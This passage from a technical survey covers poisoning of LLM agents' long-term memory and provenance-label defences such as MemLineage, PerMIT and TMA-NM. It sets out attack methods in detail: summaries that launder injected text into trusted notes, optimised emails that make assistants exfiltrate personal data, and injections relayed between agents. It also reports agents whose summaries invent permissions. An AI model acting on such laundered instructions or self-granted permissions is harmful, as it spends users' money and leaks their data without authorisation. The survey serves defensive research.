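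Xu and colleagues had six open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, write memories from malicious content. The prompt asked for helpful memories but didn't ask the models to track sources. In cases adapted from AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented the malicious content as user history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

When Qwen2.5-14B condensed the text into memories, 49.0% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action, compared with 100% when the agent stored the original text. A filter for prompt injections made no difference to the attacks that still succeeded, probably because a short note about a user's habits doesn't look like an injection.

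### Why existing labels and signatures miss it

The labels in CaMeL and FIDES disappear when a run ends, so the next run has to give the whole notes file one label. A trusted label would wrongly cover the note about TechBarn, and an untrusted label would wrongly cover the user's own instruction never to spend more than £1,000.

Many agents add their memories to the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a session (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026, *Trojan Hippo Bench*). This makes a lost source label more dangerous, because developers train models to trust the system prompt more than tool results. A note from an untrusted source can then get past defences designed for tool results, and the training may even make the model more likely to follow it.

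A digital signature can prove who wrote a memory, but not where the information in it came from. Each writer signs every memory it stores with a secret key, so the software can reject an entry that someone has slipped into the database. The note about TechBarn still has a valid signature, because the agent wrote it and signed it with its own key.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the agent rather than the attacker writes the harmful memory. The attacker plants suggestive wording in a source the agent will read, and the agent gradually turns it into an instruction as it summarizes the source and then summarizes its own summaries. Each entry in this chain is authentic, because the agent did write it.

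### Evidence that poisoned memories work

Researchers had already poisoned agents' memories in several ways, four of which Ouyang and Hou summarise. AgentPoison plants entries that the agent retrieves when a query contains a chosen trigger. MINJA adds entries through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory store. MemoryGraft plants false records of the agent's past experience. Zombie Agents is the closest to the laptop example, because the attacker's web content enters long-term memory through the agent's normal updates and causes unauthorised actions in a later session. Das and colleagues report that security researchers have also demonstrated such attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini.

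Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant to test how well such attacks work across different kinds of memory. The attacker can only send the assistant an email. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, hidden instructions in the email get into its memory and stay there unused until the user asks about money, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if all the personal data in that message reaches the attacker.

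An automated search wrote the emails. In each of up to 40 rounds, one model proposed eight variants, the software tried them on the assistant, and another model gave feedback. Das and colleagues then tested the best email on conversations with different wording and personal details. They inserted 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive question. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded with no defence, each based on 60 runs:

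| Type of memory | How it works | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent conversation | Keeps the full history and drops the oldest part when the context window fills up | 100 | 60 |
| Text search | Splits past conversations into short pieces and retrieves the eight closest to the user's message | 85 | 80 |
| List | The assistant saves facts with a tool and sees the whole list at every turn | 85 | 15 |
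| Mem0 | A separate model extracts facts and merges them with earlier ones, and the assistant sees the ten closest | 80 | 85 |

With Gemini, the attacks worked about as well after 100 sessions as they did immediately. The exact figures are less certain than you might expect from 60 runs, because the content of the sessions in between affects the results. When Das and colleagues shuffled those sessions 20 times, the attack on recent-conversation memory succeeded every time in 14 of the orders and much less often in the other six.

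Running the full search against a larger model was too expensive, so Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 with emails written for GPT-5-mini. The emails still worked in 70% of runs with text search and 35% with recent conversation, but in only 5% with the list and none with Mem0. The team expects that emails tuned to GPT-5 would do better.

### Labelling the whole session

The strictest defence that Das and colleagues tested gives every session and every memory a label. It has four rules:

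1. A session starts out trusted. It becomes untrusted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves an untrusted memory.
2. An untrusted session stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Each new memory gets the label that the session has at that moment.
4. In an untrusted session, the software blocks every tool that sends data out.

These rules are enough to stop the attack. Suppose the assistant retrieves the attacker's memory and then tries to send an email. It must have saved that memory after reading the inbox, so the earlier session was untrusted (rules 1 and 2), and the memory is untrusted too (rule 3). Retrieving the memory made the present session untrusted (rule 1), so the software blocks the email (rule 4).

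This argument holds however a memory is worded, because a summary gets the same label as a word-for-word copy. Rewriting untrusted text therefore no longer makes it appear trusted. The proof assumes that the labels reach every memory, and Das and colleagues exclude the case where an agent stores untrusted content in a memory labelled trusted. This could happen if the agent saved the text in an ordinary file and read it back with a tool that nobody had listed as a source of untrusted content.

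The rules stopped every attack in every configuration Das and colleagues tested, but also stopped useful work. The table compares the rules with three simpler defences, using Gemini 3.1 Pro with text-search memory. "Tasks completed" is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85 | 99 |
| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 30 | 89 |
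| Save only the user's own messages | 5 | 89 |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 5 | 71 |
| The four rules | 0 | 71 |

The four rules reduced the success rate to zero on two of the seven kinds of task. Both involve reading the inbox and then sending a reply, which is much of what an email assistant is for. If the assistant instead saves nothing after reading the inbox, the average is the same but it fails different tasks, because it can still reply but can't remember anything it learned from an email.

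Saving only the user's own messages cut successful attacks to 5%. Those may not have come through memory, since Gemini also leaked the data in 5% of runs when it had no memory. But this approach also stops the assistant from remembering its own suggestions, such as a study plan it drew up last week, and success on tasks of that kind fell from 95% to 25%.

Untrusted labels also spread from one session to the next. Suppose a tenth of the agent's notes are untrusted and each session retrieves eight notes at random. The chance that all eight are trusted would be 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so about 57% of sessions would retrieve at least one untrusted note. Those sessions would become untrusted, and so would every note they save. The share of untrusted notes would then rise, making later sessions even more likely to retrieve one.

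Real searches aren't random, so notes about the user's holidays may stay trusted while notes about laptops don't. With list memory, however, the assistant sees the whole list at every turn, so a single untrusted entry makes every later session untrusted.

### Tracing each note to its parents

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage system labels individual notes and checks the labels only when the agent attempts a sensitive action, so the agent can still use an untrusted note to answer a question.

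Each note's record contains its text, writer, trust level and parents, which are the notes that were in the model's context when it wrote this one. The writer signs the whole record. The software also adds a fingerprint of the record to a log that can only grow, a design that browsers use to audit websites' certificates. Deleting a note adds a deletion marker to the log. An attacker without a registered writer's key therefore can't secretly change a label or erase a note.

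The parents form a derivation graph, or lineage, in which every link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new note. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (written by an outsider). A new note c takes its level from its parents p:

```
trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ
```

The threshold τ determines which parents count. If every link between an outsider's text and a note has a weight above τ, the note is always labeled untrusted, no matter how many summaries come in between.

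Ouyang and Hou propose three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives every parent a weight of 1, so anything that was in the model's context counts. The second uses another language model to score each parent's influence. The third uses the model's internal attention values, so it requires an open model, and Ouyang and Hou haven't tested it yet.

Scoring is meant to avoid labelling a note as untrusted just because an irrelevant review was in the context. But it can also lose labels that should stay. In the paper's example, the scoring model is less confident about each successive summary, and the weight of the K-th link in the chain is 0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹:

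| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With τ = 0.30, the untrusted label disappears at the fifth link. With τ = 0.50, it disappears at the third. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 only postpones the loss to the eighth link. A higher threshold protects less because fewer parents count.

By default, MemLineage trusts any note with no parent above the threshold, including one that has lost its label. After five summaries, the agent could use a reviewer's claim to justify a purchase as if the user had made the claim.

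Ouyang and Hou call this pattern of weights realistic, but they scripted it rather than measuring it with a real scoring model. Each weight compares a summary with the one just before it, not with the original review. A scoring model might give every close paraphrase 0.9, in which case the label would never fade at these thresholds. But the scoring model also has to read the attacker's text, which might cause it to give a low score. MemLineage passes the notes to it as clearly marked data, which makes such manipulation harder but not impossible.

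The main test avoids the problem by giving every parent a weight of 1. It covers three attacks, modelled on AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and the chain of summaries, all of which succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the first, in which the entries came from an unregistered writer, while MemLineage stopped all three. However, no language model made any decisions in the test, and the attacker followed a fixed script without adapting to the defence. The results confirm that the rules work as designed, but they can't show how often real attacks would succeed.

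A small test with real models supports this. In one session, the agent summarised an outside vendor's document, and in the next it recalled only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage, although with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini.

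Ouyang and Hou looked for ways to defeat their own design and found two besides the fading weights. An agent may save a note without recording the parent it came from, and the software then treats the note as trusted. An attacker may also dilute the evidence, so that the untrusted parent scores only 0.20 while several trusted parents score highly.

Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted test. One setting blocks any sensitive action based on a note with no recorded parents. But an instruction the user dictated also has no parents, so the agent can't act on that either until the user confirms it.

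### Inferring influence from the text

Both of these systems assign labels when the agent writes a memory. NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), instead examines finished sessions and tries to work out whether an outsider's text influenced what the agent did. It doesn't block anything, but it reports suspicious actions and the path from the source to each action.

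NeuroTaint still needs a record that lasts between sessions. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the labels of the note's sources alongside it and restores them when the agent retrieves the note. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and puts the figures into a report on the fourth. The stored labels connect the report to the original document.

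That connection shows only that the document could have influenced the report. NeuroTaint then looks for evidence that it did, starting with the cheapest check:

1. It adds a random code to outside text when the agent first reads it, and looks for the code in the action.
2. It looks for shared wording. This check succeeds if the longest sequence found in both texts, in the same order, is at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
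3. It compares meanings by turning both texts into lists of numbers and measuring how similar they are. The similarity has to reach 0.60, or 0.85 if the text came from memory.
4. It splits long pages into pieces and compares each piece separately, in case the relevant passage is short.

If all four checks fail, NeuroTaint uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have taken the action if the outside text had been replaced with something neutral. This could catch the review that made the agent order from TechBarn even if none of the review's words appeared in the order, but the prediction may be wrong because the language model can only estimate how the agent would have behaved.

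Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Outside text influences the action in half of the scenarios. They also tested a version of FIDES. These are the numbers of scenarios that each system flagged:

| Scenario | Total | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
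| Influence on the choice of action, with no text carried over | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No influence | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| No influence, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

The second and third rows are part of the first, and the last is part of the fourth. The cross-session result is the most relevant and supports the argument that labels kept for only one run miss influence that passes through memory.

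The other FIDES figures are harder to interpret. As Costa and colleagues designed it, FIDES treats every later decision as untrusted once the planner has read untrusted text. It should catch cases where a poisoned search result changes the agent's next action, but the version in this test missed 23 of 40. The comparison also counts FIDES's caution as error, although FIDES is meant to stop an action that outside text might have influenced, even without evidence that it did.

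As the last row shows, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action was about the same subject as the outside text but didn't come from it. This matters for memory because a shopping agent's notes about laptops may come from the user, the manufacturer and dozens of reviewers, and they will all resemble one another. Most of NeuroTaint's misses occurred because repeated rewording or long storage in memory had left too little resemblance to detect. Text from memory also has to meet the higher similarity threshold, so a note that rewords outside text is easier to miss.

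These tests used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint flagged only 54.7% of the scenarios labelled as having influence. Part of the drop occurred because the stronger model often refused to follow the injection, leaving no influence to find. Cai and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew the thresholds and tried to stay below them. Ouyang and Hou add that NeuroTaint doesn't sign its labels, so anyone who can write to the memory store could change them.

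### Labels that spread and labels that get lost

A system that can't inspect the model's internals must either assume that everything in the context influenced a new note or estimate what did. Assuming that everything did spreads untrusted labels until few memories remain trusted. With estimates, some notes lose a label they should have kept, and an attacker can try to cause this deliberately.

For an agent that can spend money, spreading the untrusted label too far is the safer mistake. It leads to a blocked action or an extra request for approval, whereas wrongly trusting a note can lead to a purchase that nobody checks. But in Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people refused a dangerous command less often as they answered more requests. If nearly everything in memory is labelled untrusted, attacks could therefore get through as well, because the user would approve them out of habit.

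Estimates of influence are more useful where a mistake does less damage. After an attack, for example, a developer could use NeuroTaint's report to find the page the false memory came from and decide which other notes to delete. The software could keep using the broader labels to decide which actions to allow.

A system may also be able to limit the spread of untrusted labels without guessing. The four rules and MemLineage's simplest setting label so much as untrusted because the model has read everything in its context. If the shopping agent kept the reviews in opaque variables, as FIDES does, the software could track which variable went into a note and save that variable's label with it. A note about the user's budget from the same session would stay trusted. Ouyang and Hou suggest running FIDES on top of MemLineage, but they haven't tested the combination.

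The stored label would also need to list who may read the note. MemLineage records only how far to trust a memory and leaves confidentiality to other tools. If the agent saves the user's card number while in the shop and later recalls it on a forum, MemLineage has no list of permitted readers to check.

Even with perfect labels, many of the agent's notes would be marked untrusted. The note about TechBarn would stay untrusted permanently, even if the user came to like the seller, unless the system had a safe way to restore the note's authority, such as asking the user to confirm it.

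## When may a remembered value be used in a sensitive action?

Suppose the user wants a third laptop from TechBarn. If the agent's note about the seller keeps its untrusted label, the system has to block the order or interrupt the user every time. Three designs from 2026 let the agent keep such notes, but allow it to use their values in payments, emails and other consequential actions only under certain conditions.

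### Summaries that can't gain authority

Xu and colleagues propose the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. It stores each memory with fields that the model writing the memory can't change. The surrounding platform fills them in from events it has recorded, such as which channel a text arrived through or whether the user clicked a confirmation button. One of the fields is a trust level:

```
unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system
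```

Summarising may preserve information but may not raise its authority. For each claim in a memory, the rule is:

```
authority(claim) ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support the claim
```

A note that combines the user's budget with a reviewer's advice therefore has two trust levels, one for each claim. Only an event that the platform has recorded, such as a confirmation by the user, can raise either level.

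The firewall checks these levels when the agent proposes a tool call. Reading needs only external support, and opening a saved workflow needs user history. Sending, deleting, buying and changing a password need a user-confirmed source.

The firewall also ties each source to particular arguments of the call. Suppose the agent proposes an order from TechBarn, and its memory also holds a confirmed order from Northfield. The firewall looks for memories that contain "TechBarn", finds only the note from the review, and blocks the order. The Northfield confirmation doesn't change this, because it is for a different seller. If several memories match, or none matches clearly, the firewall uses the trust level of the least trusted candidate.

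Xu and colleagues tested the firewall on memories made from 3,680 web pages, about half of them malicious. These are percentages:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Filter for injection phrases | 60.9 | 98.5 |
| Same trust requirements, no source records | 0 | 0 |
| Firewall | 0 | 100 |

The perfect scores follow from the test's design, which paired every harmless page with an action the user had confirmed and every malicious page with an unconfirmed one, so correct labels were enough to decide each case. The tests with imperfect records are more informative. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and marking 10% of risky actions as less risky let 11.2% through.

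Writing the source into the memory's text does not replace these records. In one set of cases, Xu and colleagues asked the model to mention where each memory came from, but didn't check the stated source before tool calls. Attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries.

### Authority that depends on origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways for an attacker's text to gain authority:

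- **The agent summarises it.** The reviewer's claim becomes a note in the agent's own words.
- **A trusted tool repeats it.** The agent saves the claim in the user's calendar and later reads it back through a calendar tool that the system trusts.
- **Several planted texts agree.** Ten fake reviews recommend TechBarn, and the agent takes this as confirmation.

Louck calls a defence malleable if any combination of these steps can raise a memory's authority. In a non-malleable defence, for every memory x and every such combination τ:

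```
authority(τ(x)) ≤ authority(x)
```

His system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), assigns each memory a level of authority when the agent stores it, based on where the memory came from. Text from the user or a trusted tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can only inform its answers, and untrusted text can't support an action. Anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, including a trusted tool's output if the tool received such text as input.

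Outside information can still lead to an action if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it. Two services that share an owner or a database count as one source. Suppose an email gives a supplier's new account number. The agent may pay into that account if the company's supplier register and the bank's confirmation service both return that number. This is a form of robust endorsement, because nothing in the email can influence either source.

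If there aren't enough sources, the user can approve the action. The approval works once, for a particular tool, value and amount. If the account changes after the user approves the payment, the approval is void.

Louck checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing systems so that software can explore their possible states. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. None of its 3,270 reachable states lets an untrusted memory cause a consequential action without the required confirmation. A further check showed that no single step from a state that satisfies this property can break it. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of memories and sessions.

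In the model, rewording a memory changes its text and its recorded links but never its origin. The proof therefore assumes that origin labels survive. It doesn't show how a real system can tell which sources the agent used for a note, a gap Louck acknowledges. One of his supporting studies traced a value to its source by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

Louck tested the design with eight models. The first two columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last shows how often the agent acted without asking on an uncorroborated value from an untrusted source when the action was legitimate.

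| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Acted without asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Judging memories by their text | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Tracking lineage | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Labels that last one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five defences let the agent carry out legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. But the other defences are Louck's simplified versions of published designs. His version of CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as trusted, so it was bound to fail. His lineage tracker trusts any note that has lost its link to its source, which MemLineage's strictest settings don't do. In a test with three models, a stricter version reduced successful attacks through summaries from 78% to zero. It still let through 74% of attacks that used a trusted tool, and it blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

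The case against judging memories by their text is stronger. Louck had a model score memories for maliciousness and tried different thresholds for blocking them. The only threshold that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) supports this by proving a limit on how well any check based on text alone can separate a laundered record from a legitimate one.

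Trusted sources can also be compromised. In another three-model test, no attacks succeeded when one source was compromised, but 67% succeeded when two independent sources were. Requiring three sources reduced the success rate to zero. Louck recommends requiring at least three for large payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

A company may have such sources for its suppliers, but someone buying a laptop at home probably has no trusted register of good sellers. TMA-NM would then ask the user about TechBarn, and ask again for every later order. It would also let the agent recommend TechBarn because of a fake review, since it restricts only the agent's actions, not its answers.

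### PerMIT's seven operations

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps the planner from reading untrusted memories at all until someone approves them. It trusts only what the user has typed and values that the user, or a model acting for them, has confirmed. All tool output and any text the user pastes in are untrusted.

In PerMIT, the planner can use memory only through seven operations. A quarantined model called the reader searches untrusted memories for the planner, which receives handles, PerMIT's version of opaque variables.

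| Operation | Effect | What the planner gets back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `write` | Stores a note that the planner has written | An acknowledgement |
| `recall` | Looks up one memory | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| `fill` | Has the reader search untrusted memories | A handle |
| `crystallize` | Has the reader write a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
| `display` | Shows something to the user | An acknowledgement |
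| `confirm` | Asks for approval of an exact value for a particular use | The decision |
| `evict` | Deletes a memory | An acknowledgement |

A search returns the same kind of handle whether or not it finds anything. Otherwise an attacker could signal the planner by controlling which searches succeed.

When the planner passes a handle to a tool, a check called the gate automatically runs `confirm` and displays the exact text behind the handle, where it came from and what the user asked for. If the use is confirmed, PerMIT makes a trusted copy of the text for that tool and leaves the original untrusted.

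A value that the planner writes out itself can go to a sensitive tool without approval only if it exactly matches something the user typed or has already approved for that tool. The planner can read notes it has stored with `write`, but they never count as authorisation. One drawback is that the agent needs approval to send an email it has composed.

### A poisoned memory across two sessions

Jiang and colleagues follow one attack through the system:

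1. In the first session, the user types the phone number of their dentist, Dr. Lee. The planner searches the web for the dentist, and one result contains a planted instruction to forward the user's saved files to a stranger.
2. PerMIT stores the results as untrusted and sends the planner only an acknowledgement. The planner has the reader summarise them and receives a handle. Even if the summary contains the planted instruction, the planner can't read it.
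3. In the second session, the user asks the agent to email Dr. Lee's number to their sister, and types her address. The planner calls `fill` to find the number and gets another handle.
4. The planner calls the email tool with the sister's address and the handle. The address needs no approval because the user typed it, but the handle opens the gate.
5. If the handle leads to the planted instruction, the gate displays that text and the user can reject it. If it leads to the right number, the user approves it and the email goes out.
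6. The agent can later email the same number without asking. Using it with a different tool needs a new approval.

No text from the web reached the planner in this example, so its plan was never at risk. A planted instruction is easy to spot at the gate, but if the web page had given a false phone number instead, the user would have had to notice a few wrong digits.

### The two theorems

The first theorem, Action Integrity, covers the values that reach sensitive tools. For every argument v in every call to a sensitive tool t:

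```
v ∈ Typed   or   (v, t) ∈ Confirmed
```

When a sensitive action uses a remembered value, the user has either typed that exact value or approved it for the tool being used. This holds for any attack and any number of steps, provided that the labels match the sources, stored memories don't change, the gate displays values accurately, and approvals reflect what the user wants.

The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, covers the planner's behaviour. It compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting point, the same typed input and the same random choices. The untrusted content can be completely different. DT is the record of everything PerMIT displayed and every decision at the gate, and Beh is everything the planner did:

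```
DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂)   ⟹   Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)
```

The planner behaves identically whenever the displays and decisions are identical, so an attacker can change what the agent does only by changing something PerMIT displays or someone's decision about it. After an incident, an investigator would therefore know that the attack left a trace in the record of displays and decisions.

Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems with Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The check covers the core system for one user but not the shared memories, and it can't show that the software in use matches the model.

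Their own tests had such a mismatch. They reran the Trojan Hippo benchmark with its four rules for labelling whole sessions, which should stop every attack. But with GLM-5 as the assistant's model, two of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two kinds of memory. Searching the inbox marked the session untrusted in one part of the code, but not in the part that decides whether an email may go out.

### Who decides at the gate

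For PerMIT's own tests on Trojan Hippo, Jiang and colleagues put each malicious email into untrusted memory. They let the agent respond to a sensitive request, and also tried directly to pass the attacker's address from memory to the email tool. They used five kinds of gate. "Tasks completed" is again the average over seven kinds of ordinary task, and all figures are percentages:

| Memory and gate | Successful attacks, by model | Tasks: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tasks: GLM-5 | Tasks: Kimi K2.5 | Tasks: GPT-5.4 |
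| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text search, no defence | 0–80 | 86 | 73 | 68 | 99 |
| Text search, session labels | 0 | 47 | 53 | 48 | 67 |
| PerMIT, approves everything | 0–10 | 97 | 93 | 91 | 89 |
| PerMIT, always decides correctly | 0 | 97 | 93 | 91 | 89 |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 0 | 93 | 88 | 91 | 83 |
| PerMIT, Qwen-3.5-2B decides | 0 | 87 | 83 | 78 | 79 |
| PerMIT, Qwen-3.5-4B decides | 0 | 83 | 84 | 71 | 84 |

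PerMIT lets the agent do far more than the session labels allow. With three of the four models, it outperformed the undefended agent, but probably because its reader searches memory better, not because of the gate.

The zeros are weak evidence of how well the models judge requests. Even with a gate that approved everything, at least 90% of the attacks failed, because the reader often returned a harmless value or refused to cooperate. The models at the gate therefore had few dangerous requests to catch. Nobody adapted the attacks to these models either, and Jiang and colleagues list adaptive attacks as an open question. A model at the gate also has to read the attacker's text, so its approval isn't a robust endorsement.

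Their false rejections are easier to measure. The agent's own model rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate requests, and the two small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%. The larger Qwen model wasn't consistently better.

In a set of harmless checks, the gate triggered about one approval request per check. A person would have to answer these requests and, as in a browser, would run the same risk of approving them out of habit. But PerMIT shows where a value came from, so a request about TechBarn would show the user that the name came from a web page, which a plain request to click "Buy now" would not.

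### Memories that many people confirm

PerMIT also lets a community share the work of checking memories. Each approval is a signed record of one person's decision about an exact text and tool. Once enough people have approved a shared memory for a tool, the memory becomes community-confirmed, and others can then use it with that tool without approving it themselves. Each person or agent counts once per memory.

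In the tested setup, a memory needs ten approvals. A single rejection halts this process, and the next people who need that memory, up to 31 of them, vote on it. Twenty approvals clear the memory, and twelve rejections remove it. One rejection isn't enough to delete a memory because attackers could then wipe out useful knowledge by rejecting everything.

Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned memory gets through. Suppose each honest reviewer catches it 60% of the time, and the attacker controls two accounts, one of which can sit on the panel.

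- **Without a dispute:** The attacker supplies two approvals, so eight honest reviewers all have to miss the poison. The chance is 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.07%.
- **Through the panel:** The attacker supplies one vote, so at least 19 of 30 honest members have to miss it. The chance is about 0.83%.

The combined rate is about 0.9% per attempt. In simulations with five billion attempts, the actual rate stayed below the limit, even when the attacker adapted. A simulated community of 120 users needed 38% fewer approvals per person than if each user had checked alone.

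The result depends heavily on the 60% catch rate. If reviewers caught poison only as often as people refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's test (13.6%), all eight would miss it about 31% of the time (0.864⁸), and a panel would almost certainly approve it. Adding reviewers also helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

The live test used communities of 12 to 90 agents with no people involved. The agents solved customer-support problems for a simulated phone company, saved what they had learned and reviewed each other's notes. The largest communities produced between 45 and 64 confirmed memories. Reviews per agent stayed roughly level or fell as community size increased from 24 to 90 agents.

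Jiang and colleagues then gave the memories from the 90-agent communities to new agents with the same models. The table shows average scores out of 100 on 24 new tasks, each tried twice:

| Model | No shared memories | Community-confirmed | All shared memories, unfiltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 88.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 100.0 |

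The confirmed memories clearly helped Sonnet and Kimi, while GLM-5 had little room to improve. In a similar test with a bank, the confirmed memories made no detectable difference, probably because the agents could already look up what they needed. All three models scored higher with the unfiltered memories, so the filter may be discarding useful knowledge along with anything dangerous.

Jiang and colleagues also submitted twelve memories containing injections, and none became community-confirmed. That is encouraging, but twelve is a small number, and they didn't report whether individual agents approved any of them. Every agent in a community also used the same kind of model, so a false but plausible fact that fooled one reviewer could well have fooled the rest, which is when counting approvals helps least.

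### What an approval allows later

In PerMIT, a trusted value is one that someone has authorised, whether or not it is correct, so both theorems hold even if the user approves a false value. If a fake review recommends TechBarn and the user approves TechBarn, the order goes there, as the first theorem requires.

An approval is also limited to one value and one tool, but not to a particular purpose, time or combination with other values. If the user approves TechBarn's account number for the payment tool in order to buy a laptop, the agent can later use that number for a different payment, as long as the user has typed or approved the amount at some point. The user may never have seen the account number and that amount together.

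An attacker could exploit this if the user lets the planner read untrusted text, which PerMIT treats as a separate kind of approval. An instruction in the text can't introduce a new account number, but it could cause the planner to pay an account that the user approved months ago. Jiang and colleagues suggest reviewing combinations of memories together and letting approvals expire, but they haven't tested combined review, and their proofs don't cover expiring approvals.

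Louck's single-use approvals prevent this kind of reuse but require more approval requests. Xu and colleagues' firewall can limit an approval to an amount or a date, but their tests used only yes-or-no approvals.

| | Memory firewall | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the planner read untrusted memories? | Yes | Yes | Only after approval |
| Does it trust any tools? | Yes, if their inputs are trusted | Yes, if they are on a list and their inputs are trusted | No |
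| What allows an untrusted value into an action? | A recorded confirmation for the same target | Two independent sources or the user | Approval of the exact value, by one user or a community |
| How long does approval last? | As long as its stated scope | One action | Until someone deletes the approved copy |
| What has to be right besides the labels? | The risk levels and the matching of values to memories | The tracing of values and the independence of the sources | The decision at the gate |

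TMA-NM is the best fit for payments when independent records exist, because two matching records are better evidence than approval from a tired user. PerMIT suits repeated, low-value tasks, because users would stop reading the requests if they were asked about the same seller every time. It also isolates the planner, which protects against instructions in memory that never supply a value themselves. Developers can combine PerMIT with single-use approvals for large payments.

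All three designs keep approvals in records that the model can't edit, which guards against the model's own errors as well as attackers. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents whose own summaries create permissions that nobody gave, or omit that a permission was withdrawn. A protected record prevents the invented permissions, but a withdrawn permission remains usable unless the record is changed too. If the user falls out with TechBarn and only mentions it in conversation, the order tool will still accept PerMIT's approved copy of the name until someone deletes it.

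## Do labels survive when one agent hands work to another?

Many systems split a task between several agents so that each has only the tools it needs. For the laptop purchase, a browsing agent might read the shop's pages and report to a coordinating agent, which then instructs a purchasing agent that holds the user's card details. Passing a task, message or result from one agent to another is called a handoff.

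Suppose a review says that business customers should order five laptops at a time from TechBarn. The browsing agent includes this in its report, and the coordinator copies the report into its instruction to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent hasn't opened a web page, and it treats the coordinator as its user. If the instruction arrives as plain text, the purchasing agent may mistake the reviewer's words for the coordinator's request.

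An attack can become more effective when one agent passes it to another. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard injections against Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, and none of 24 runs led to the attacker's exact action. In another 24 runs, a relay agent passed on the attacker's action along with the user's task, and the final agent had instructions to attempt both. Sonnet carried out the attacker's action every time, although Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so only twice. The instructions made the attack much easier, so these runs show how far an agent may trust another agent's message, but not how often a relay would pass on an attack.

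### Why protecting each agent isn't enough

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested a system in which every agent ran CaMeL and so wrote its whole plan before seeing any untrusted data. A coordinator could call a database agent and a notification agent as if they were tools. The user asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants' details on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. In simplified form, the coordinator's plan was:

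```
details = database_agent("Get the applicants' details")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise", details)
notification_agent("Send Julie this on Slack: " + summary)
```

The injection changed neither this plan nor the database agent's. The problem is in the last line. The coordinator's planner never reads `summary`, which is an untrusted value. But the notification agent received the whole string as its user's request, so its own planner read it and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

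Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Each agent had control-flow integrity, because it followed a plan based only on input it had received as trusted, but the system as a whole did not. The tests used no security policies, but a rule that recipients must be trusted would probably not have helped. The attacker's address reached the notification agent inside its user's request, so CaMeL would have labelled the address trusted.

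Running CaMeL in every agent does stop attacks that need to hijack a single agent. An earlier attack, OMNI-Leak, uses text in a public database to make the database agent query a private database. It failed in all five trials against this setup because the text couldn't add a query to a plan the agent had already written.

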